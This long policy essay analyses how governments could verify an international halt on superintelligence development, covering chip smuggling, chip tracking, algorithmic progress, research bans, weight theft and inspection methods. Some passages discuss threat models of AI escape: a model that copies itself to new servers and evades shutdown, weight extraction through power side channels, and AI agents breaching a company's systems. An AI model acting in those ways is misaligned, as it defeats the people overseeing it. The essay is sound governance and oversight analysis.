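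According to a review of the policies in eight proposals, the proposals focus mostly on preventing escape and less on acquisition and hidden capacity. Aguirre's plan and one other include no way to find hidden facilities. Only two of the eight, including the MIRI draft, have measures to detect illegal trade in chips. These counts are a rough guide because they show whether a proposal includes a policy, not whether the policy would work. In addition, four of the proposals are verification studies, which were not meant to be complete agreements.

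The second, more worrying finding is that detection of hidden capacity is likely to fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect problems at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

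Their figure rests on thin evidence, largely from one computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also assumes nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, the authors can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

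The clusters that satellites can reliably find are about 600 times larger than the legal limit in the MIRI draft. Finding illegal clusters too small for satellites to detect reliably would require sales records, electricity bills, informants and police work. Sales records would help a lot, since analysts have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the rest with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

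The paper is more optimistic about the other two jobs. If inspectors can't track new chips, governments can halt production at a few factories, and if inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, governments can cut its power. Both measures are technically sound, but the paper leaves out law, commerce and national sovereignty, which could stop a government from using either.

### Smuggled chips

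The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which partly tests how well governments can control who acquires them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It added up chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many chips sellers were handling inside China. The first method gave about 530,000 chips and the second about 700,000, and the combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000 chips, and the main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

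The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 169,000. But Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

In the largest alleged scheme, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the employees allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If so, inspectors who only count boxes may mistake dummy equipment for real hardware.

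Another warning sign is a mismatch in trade records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling under a global agreement could differ from smuggling under the export controls, which are an American policy that China never accepted. Selling the restricted chips isn't illegal inside China. Under the MIRI draft, China would be a founding member with a duty to find them. Smuggling could be much harder if the governments at both ends were trying to stop it. It could also be easier if one of those governments secretly wanted a reserve of unregistered chips and already knew people who could supply it.

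In either case, when an agreement began, there would already be a large stock of chips whose owners have practice in hiding them. If 1% of the stock Epoch AI estimates stayed hidden in one working cluster, it could reach the MIRI limit in about three and a half days.

### Chips that report their location

One proposed remedy is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress that would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and warn the government if they suspect diversion. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* listed it among several proposals still pending in December 2026.

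A semiconductor trade association that includes Nvidia has publicly called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

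Nvidia then announced on 30 November 2026 that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 processors. The world's stock had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

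The software also sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

Tracking under the Chip Security Act would show where a chip is but wouldn't switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to check that it holds a valid licence before connecting. The MIRI draft also lists remote deactivation as an option but would start with physical inspection. It estimates that secure controls built into chips could take two to five years to develop, and the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install the required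 update.

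## Algorithmic progress and limits on AI research

A limit on chips weakens as AI methods improve, because the same amount of computing then produces a more capable system. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of computing to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If the FLOP needed falls threefold each year, a result that takes 900 chips today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

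### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate is that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given language-model score by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. The computing needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems.

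Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers arrived at about 6 times a year. Tests of AI go out of date quickly because models soon reach full marks, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Their method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, which allows a comparison of two models that never took the same test. To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

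*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training FLOP, *k* is the capability that extra computing buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The rise in *b* over time, converted into computing, gives the rate of progress.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how fast the least computing any model had used to reach a given capability level, such as a score of 30 on an index of ten tests, fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was about 60-fold. As a rough check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one overtook the older after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the computing, equivalent to a 40-fold drop per year.

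None of these figures is reliable. The 6 depends on a value of *k* from twelve models, all in Meta's Llama series, and its 95% intervals run from 2 to 50. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Scher's results for single capability levels range from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which is a bad sign for the method. Scher doesn't trust the exact number either, and his overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. But the commenter agreed that 3 is too low for what Scher was measuring.

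Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers know that the capability is possible, and they can train on the output of a model that already has it. An actor trying to build the first superintelligence has no such model to copy. The catch-up figures therefore probably overstate how fast the compute needed for a first superintelligence falls, though they are suitable for estimating how existing capabilities spread. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both earlier studies, guesses that algorithmic progress across all stages of training reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 each year. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

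Even so, every value in the range is a problem for a plan that controls only chips. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln *g* years. The table applies this formula to the earlier example of a criminal group with 500 chips and a dangerous system that needs 50,000 chips for a year.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Time until 500 chips are enough | Chips needed after two years |
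|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5,600 |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1,400 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 500 |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 195 |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 14 |

At the fastest rate of algorithmic progress, a cluster that is legal and unmonitored under the MIRI draft would be large enough within two years. Even at the slowest rate, a single chip would be enough after ten years.

### What happens when large experiments stop?

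All these estimates come from years when training runs for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A halt would end that growth, and some of the measured progress may depend on it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from small modern language models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. The 2024 study implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations that Gundlach's group tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and others in the literature contributed another factor of less than 10.

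Much of the rest seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, because its advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. It needed 6.3 times less computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Progress may therefore have come largely from one or two old ideas that became more useful as training runs grew, rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

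If so, a cap on training runs would slow algorithmic progress considerably even without a ban on research. But the largest runs in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about real models rely on extrapolating from there to 10²³. The MIRI draft would still allow approved runs of up to 10²⁴, a million times larger than anything in the experiments. Epoch AI's newsletter also points out that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which this explanation doesn't predict.

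In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that a large share of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers now filter web text heavily and generate much of their training material with other models. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from a larger model's output and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. People could keep improving data during a halt without any large training runs.

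The requirement would probably fall more slowly during a halt than it does now, but how much more slowly is unknown. Any plan that assumes it would stop falling relies on experiments with tiny models.

### Distributed training and new paradigms

Distributed training spreads one training run across many small sites. It would let an actor assemble the computing a dangerous system needs from clusters each small enough to go unmonitored, though it wouldn't reduce the total required. Barnett suggests that if better techniques overcame the slow connections between sites, governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for signs of such training in their traffic. A lower limit would mean inspecting many more owners, and a competent violator might disguise the traffic.

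A new paradigm, a different basic approach to building AI, could suddenly reduce the computing needed. The MIRI draft estimates that the Transformer alone cut it by about 7 times, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times at the scale of 2017. A jump like that would give inspectors little warning. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

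Reasoning models also weaken limits on training FLOP, though less severely, because they gain ability by working longer on each problem after training. Barnett rates the damage from algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse. People would still know a published method even if governments confiscated chips.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore restricts research as well as chips. It covers four kinds of work:

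- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- distributed training and other ways around the training limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Efficient chips are on the list because they use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. An international office would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to forbid, and could change the categories later. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing forbidden work.

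The draft says that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but necessary here, because AI improves through both computing and methods, and limiting one leaves the other free to advance. If methods become three times as efficient each year, inspectors must find clusters a third as large each year, and eventually home computers become dangerous. The draft favors banning some research over monitoring everyone's computer. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

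They also think few people would have to stop their work. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. It also estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. These figures are rough. Published contributor lists for six leading models total about 2,700 names, and some companies publish no list. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, so the ban on chip research would affect many more specialists than the smaller figures suggest.

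Some of these people would lose their jobs and might be tempted to work for a violator. The draft cites a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

### Checking compliance

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance, whatever research an agreement ends up forbidding.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
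|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of how people use models |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Security for unpublished methods, limits on models that can do AI research |

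Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects. Rewards for informants could help. The American securities regulator offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of code and model use that alert a human only when something looks wrong. Inspectors would need to know that the checking system had seen all the code and that nobody could trick it.

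He also thinks highly of reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips. A secret team might invent a method on a small hidden cluster but need a large data centre to exploit it, and an inspector there could spot the unfamiliar method. He has less faith in signed promises from employees, which a competent violator could easily fake. The rankings are his informal judgement and don't come from trials. He remains uncertain whether countries could verify a research ban overall.

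The hardest problem is secret data centres, which needn't be large. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that reliably finds clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

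A ban could also deter researchers. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls that figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold fall would take 42 years instead of 4.2 at the slowest rate in the table above, and 11 years instead of 1.1 at the fastest, so a chip limit could remain effective through a ten-year halt. However, progress might slow by less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. The law would also do little to deter a secret government programme.

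### Free inquiry, vague boundaries and enforcement

A ban on teaching and publishing restricts speech. A lecturer who explained a new training method could be committing a crime. The law is unsettled even for nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has treated their design as secret from the moment of discovery. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

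Supporters can reply that scientists have accepted limits on dangerous work before. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. That precedent is fairly weak, because the guidelines were voluntary and covered specific experiments, while an AI ban would be compulsory and could end careers. A better reply is that unrestricted research would eventually require far more intrusive monitoring, though this persuades only people who already think AI development must stop.

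The boundaries of the ban are hard to draw. A technique that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might also help a general-purpose model, and Scher notes that nobody can easily predict what research will lead to. Safety research has the same problem. Training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety work, and it also made the models much more useful. A ban that stopped such work could prevent the progress that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

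The MIRI draft would let researchers ask the international office for a ruling, much as an American agency decides what counts as a nuclear secret. This would help honest researchers, but it would also give officials power over a whole science. Scher warns that bad actors could use the same mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

People with a few chips could still break the rules undetected. A ban can slow the field without catching all of them, since most researchers want a salary, colleagues and a legal job. The draft expresses less confidence about new paradigms. It concedes that a project to develop one might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that one success could defeat the agreement.

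### AI systems that do research

Interviews, job records and whistleblowers are useful only while people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but with capable enough AI it would need only chips. It might have no staff to inform on it and no famous scientists whose disappearance a rival government could notice.

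Recent measurements suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, at least the programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is one project, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, an explanation that doesn't require AI systems to be improving themselves.

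A self-sustaining loop would also require AI research to improve AI systems fast enough to keep speeding itself up, and neither measurement shows this happening. Whether it could happen depends on the returns to research, *r*, defined so that doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research, at a speed proportional to their efficiency. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, each takes about 41% longer, and progress slows.

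Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho argues that some of the gains these estimates attribute to research may have come from bigger training runs. If so, a shortage of computing power would hold the loop back. He thinks explosive progress is unlikely but gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve software efficiency 100,000-fold in a year, enough that the system that took 50,000 chips would need less than one.

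A halt on large training runs would make that shortage worse for anyone trying to start such a loop. It would also leave big data centres running existing models, which the MIRI draft allows. In August 2025, the draft described those models as not obviously capable enough to advance the research much. The Codex figures are a reason to recheck that judgement.

Scher suggests scanning what people ask models to do, allowing chips to run only approved models, and keeping new models bad at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. Closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists. But the scans and lists of approved models work only on chips that inspectors have found, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The limit on code would not affect capable models that developers have already trained.

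## What changes once a dangerous model has been trained

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few chips. Governments can concentrate on large data centres until someone trains a dangerous model, but after that they have to worry about every machine able to run it.

A finished model consists mainly of its numerical parameters, or weights. The weights of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run such a model at a useful speed, a cluster has to hold the weights in its chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 H100s can just about hold them, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. A future dangerous model could be larger, though.

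If the criminal group with 500 smuggled chips stole a finished superintelligence, its breakout time would fall to the time needed to copy the file and start the model.

### Which models count as dangerous

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four criteria:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help someone develop a directly harmful system.
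- Someone could modify it to cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it to help develop a directly harmful system.

A model well short of superintelligence can count as dangerous if it is good enough at AI research, even if it could do little damage by itself. Barnett thinks the temptation to build such a model may be especially strong, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can, say, design weapons.

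The word "substantially" is the weak point in Barnett's threshold. He treats existing models as not catastrophically dangerous, so his plan would let people keep using them. But programmers already use AI to speed up AI research, and he admits that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous development by itself. Developers could pass his threshold without anyone noticing, and someone who reads "substantially" loosely could argue that they already have.

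How much damage a research model can do also depends on how many copies are running. A thief with 13 chips can run one copy, while a company with 100,000 chips could run more than 7,000. Barnett acknowledges that if a model is dangerous only when run with a lot of computing power, dangerous use may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. A stolen model that can do harm by itself is therefore a more urgent problem than one that only helps with research.

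### What governments could not reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer reasoning | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
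| Dangerous models | Development; release or theft; release of models that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The ratings are his own judgement, and dangerous models are the only group in which he considers every loss almost impossible to reverse. A government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them next year, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The groups also affect one another. For example, losing track of chips matters largely because somebody could use them to train a dangerous model.

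### Copying, theft and deletion

If a company trains a dangerous model and then deletes it, copies may still exist. During training, the company will have spread copies of the weights across many chips and saved checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at different stages. An employee or a hacker may have taken one before the deletion. Copying a terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours.

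Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile, but watching a company erase one drive doesn't show them whether other drives hold copies of the weights. Even tamper-proof logs of the training run wouldn't rule out hidden copies, because attackers can sometimes extract weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider.

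A country that deletes a dangerous model can't prove to a rival that it has done so, so the rival has a reason to build its own. Barnett thinks that creating such a model should at least trigger monitoring of everything its developer runs, along with surveillance against theft. He adds that this may come too late if someone has already copied the model.

His rating for development alone seems a little too pessimistic about the prevention target. A company with excellent security might hold the only copies for years, so no one else could run the model. An agreement between rivals is more fragile because it depends on what each side can show the other.

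If the weights get out, the situation is much worse. Authorities might contain a leak to a small group, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody in the group had passed the weights on. A dangerous model that could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and evade shutdown would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to such a system, including disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding against such pulses.

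### Controlling every machine that can run the model

Barnett gives two ways to control inference: scanning for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, and letting chips run only approved models. Scher suggests the same two for AI systems that do research. Either method would have to cover small clusters as well as large ones.

The world's roughly 20 million AI chips could make up at most 2,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, but about 1.5 million clusters of 13. Most chips are in large data centres, so the real number of small clusters is far lower, but a violator needs only one that inspectors have missed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise says that all inference must be known and monitored.

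They prefer to keep the weights inside one data centre with very strong security and to watch that site closely. They also suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. Text could get in and out, but the group would be little use for a large training run spread over many sites. The slow connection would also delay theft. At one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte would take about three months, though someone could still carry the data out on a drive. Most of the mechanisms they review need years of development.

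Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record the time and a hash of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code, computed from data, that changes if the data change. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. This could expose secret work, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

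Controlling how people use a trained model is more intrusive than limiting training. To enforce a training limit, inspectors need to know how much computing large sites use for training. To catch forbidden uses of a finished model, they may need to know what people ask it, and those questions can include medical records, legal problems or military plans. A list of approved models would reveal less about users, but every capable machine would need a lock that blocks models not on the list.

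Cryptography might eventually let operators prove what they ran without revealing their data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that one leading method still required an enormous amount of extra computing in early 2025 and didn't keep a model's design secret.

### How long would a few companies keep the capability?

Secrecy and good security protect a model only until somebody publishes an equivalent. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the gap at 93 days on 3 December.

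The gap is longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model from the previous November. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, so the gap may not be narrowing steadily. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

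These figures measure the time from one public release to another. Companies may have had the closed models for some time before releasing them, so the delay between training and open publication could be longer. Tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) could widen the gap to about nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

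If dangerous capabilities spread at the same speed, governments would have perhaps three to nine months after a dangerous closed model appeared to stop others from publishing an equivalent, though theft could leave them no time at all. The MIRI draft allows 120 days just to find clusters above sixteen chips, and that period starts only once countries have agreed.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. At that rate, a government that failed to stop the publication of a dangerous model would soon have to monitor home computers. A halt on training and research should slow this trend, but it wouldn't affect models people already downloaded.

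### Acting before anyone can prove the danger

Barnett concludes that governments shouldn't wait for clear evidence, because the proof may arrive together with the dangerous model. He recommends five measures that stop short of a halt and that he considers fairly cheap:

1. Find existing stocks of AI chips, enforce export controls, and require new chips to report their location in order to work. Encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips.
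2. Keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and allow advanced equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections later.
3. Pay for or require research on chip monitoring that can withstand attack by a state.
4. Make developers report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers. Audits and resident inspectors could come later.
5. Have the United States and China exchange information on their data centres and on what their unreleased systems can do.

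A rough calculation helps to test the argument. Let *p* be the chance that governments will need to restrain AI, *q* the extra chance that they fail because they waited, *L* the loss if they fail, and *c* the cost of acting now. Acting now is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, both invented figures, governments should accept losses of up to 2% of *L*. If *L* is the death of everyone alive, the burden of a chip register is far below that limit. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% of people dying each year, about 2.2% of those now alive would die during a three-year halt, assuming that superintelligence would have saved them. On these numbers, a halt is narrowly unjustified if only living people count, but easily justified if future generations count for much. The argument from irreversibility is therefore much stronger for Barnett's five measures than for stopping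 development today.

When AI improves gradually, the last safe model may sometimes give a warning, which would make *q* smaller. Governments can't count on gradual improvement, though, because in April 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

A more serious objection is that an irreversible release needn't cause irreversible harm, because defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts how Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. A critic in the same article replied that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks that AI's cyber risks began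 to materialise in October 2026, with a wave of critical software flaws. He also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. This is some evidence that society can adapt to dangerous tools, but people can patch software after an attack, whereas they couldn't repair the damage after losing control of a superintelligence.

Barnett's measures also have side effects that make *c* larger than it looks. He warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance, and a new chip register could prompt them to start. Steering customers towards rented computing would strengthen a few large companies, and he lists AI companies' political influence as another threat to restraint.

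None of the five measures directly protects weights from theft or restricts their publication, which is odd because so much of his argument depends on both. Scher and Thiergart do include weight security in the work that has to start early. Better security would place little burden on the public. A ban on publishing the weights of nearly dangerous models would place a greater one, because users would lose the ability to run those models privately and researchers would lose access that some safety work requires. Governments would also have to set the threshold for the ban before anyone knew where the danger began.

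## Verifying that rival states comply

A government that halts its own AI development will want to know that its rivals have halted too. To check, it needs to know how many chips each rival has, where they are, what they are being used for, and whether the rival is running a secret project.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and his co-authors turn this into four checks. Each state first declares its large clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check that:

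1. the chips really did the declared work
2. the declared work follows the rules
3. the declared chips did no other work
4. the state has no undeclared clusters.

If all four hold, the state can't have used a large amount of computing to break the rules. But a state that wants to cheat needs only one gap in verification and will choose the widest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations inside declared data centres but only 30% of hidden clusters, the agreement's real detection rate is about 30%.

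Baker's team uses "large" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, far above the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen. Many of the methods below work much less well as clusters shrink, because fewer people know about a small cluster and its activity can fall within measurement error.

### Finding chips and secret projects

Most chips would come under monitoring because their owners declared them. Inspectors could visit the declared sites and count, which needs no new technology.

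Sales records help to show what the owners left out, but they show who bought a chip better than where it is. Analysts have traced most AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's project to map data centres had identified the buildings housing only 15% of them. That project looked only for very large sites and used public sources, so a treaty body with legal access to company records should find more. If the parties also track every new chip from the factory, they only have to find the hidden stock once, when the agreement begins.

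Power records can reveal a large site but are nearly useless for finding the smallest illegal clusters. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 1,000 chips draw 1.3 megawatts and sixteen draw about 21 kilowatts, less than a typical fast charger for one electric car. Power records also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

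Satellite images have similar limits, but inspectors can get them without the rival's help. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recommends them as an independent check on what companies publish about their data centres.

The remaining evidence comes from people. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and official interviews as ready within a year, but how well they would work is less clear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A small, carefully chosen team would be hard to expose by either method. Intelligence agencies don't need the rival's permission, but outsiders may be unable to check their evidence, so a government could know that a rival was cheating and still fail to convince the other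 parties.

### Checking what declared chips did

Suppose a company says it spent three months training a medical model. Inspectors could check the claim by repeating parts of the work:

1. During training, the company saves snapshots of the model's weights and records which data it used between them.
2. It gives the inspectors a hash of each record, so that it can't alter the records later without being caught.
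3. The inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust.
4. They compare each result with the company's next snapshot.
5. They estimate how much work the chips could have done, for example from power meters, and check that the declared jobs account for all of it.

The repeated intervals test whether the declared work is real. The final step looks for time the chips could have spent on something else.

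No one has yet made verification reliable for frontier training runs. Ansari reports that existing methods aren't provably secure and that no production system can handle runs of that size at an acceptable cost. Repeating a calculation can also give a slightly different answer, so inspectors need to distinguish harmless variation from a false record.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes it for both training and inference. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is false and inspectors test *n* random pieces, their chance of finding at least one false piece is

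1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

If 1% of a site's records are false, testing 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, even if the site has millions. This assumes that the records are complete and that each test recognises a false one. Sampling suits large training runs, because they fill much of a site's records, but it would almost certainly miss a single dangerous request to a finished model.

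Complete records require monitoring the chips' traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes doing this with passive splitters on the optical cables, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Testing the device against a hostile state's best engineers would take much more work.

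### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or restricting their use. The table shows nine of them. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a site | Usable now |
| Trade records | Where exported chips went | Usable now |
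| Electricity monitoring | Which sites use a lot of power | Usable now, but recognising AI work is near-term |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training AI | Usable now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
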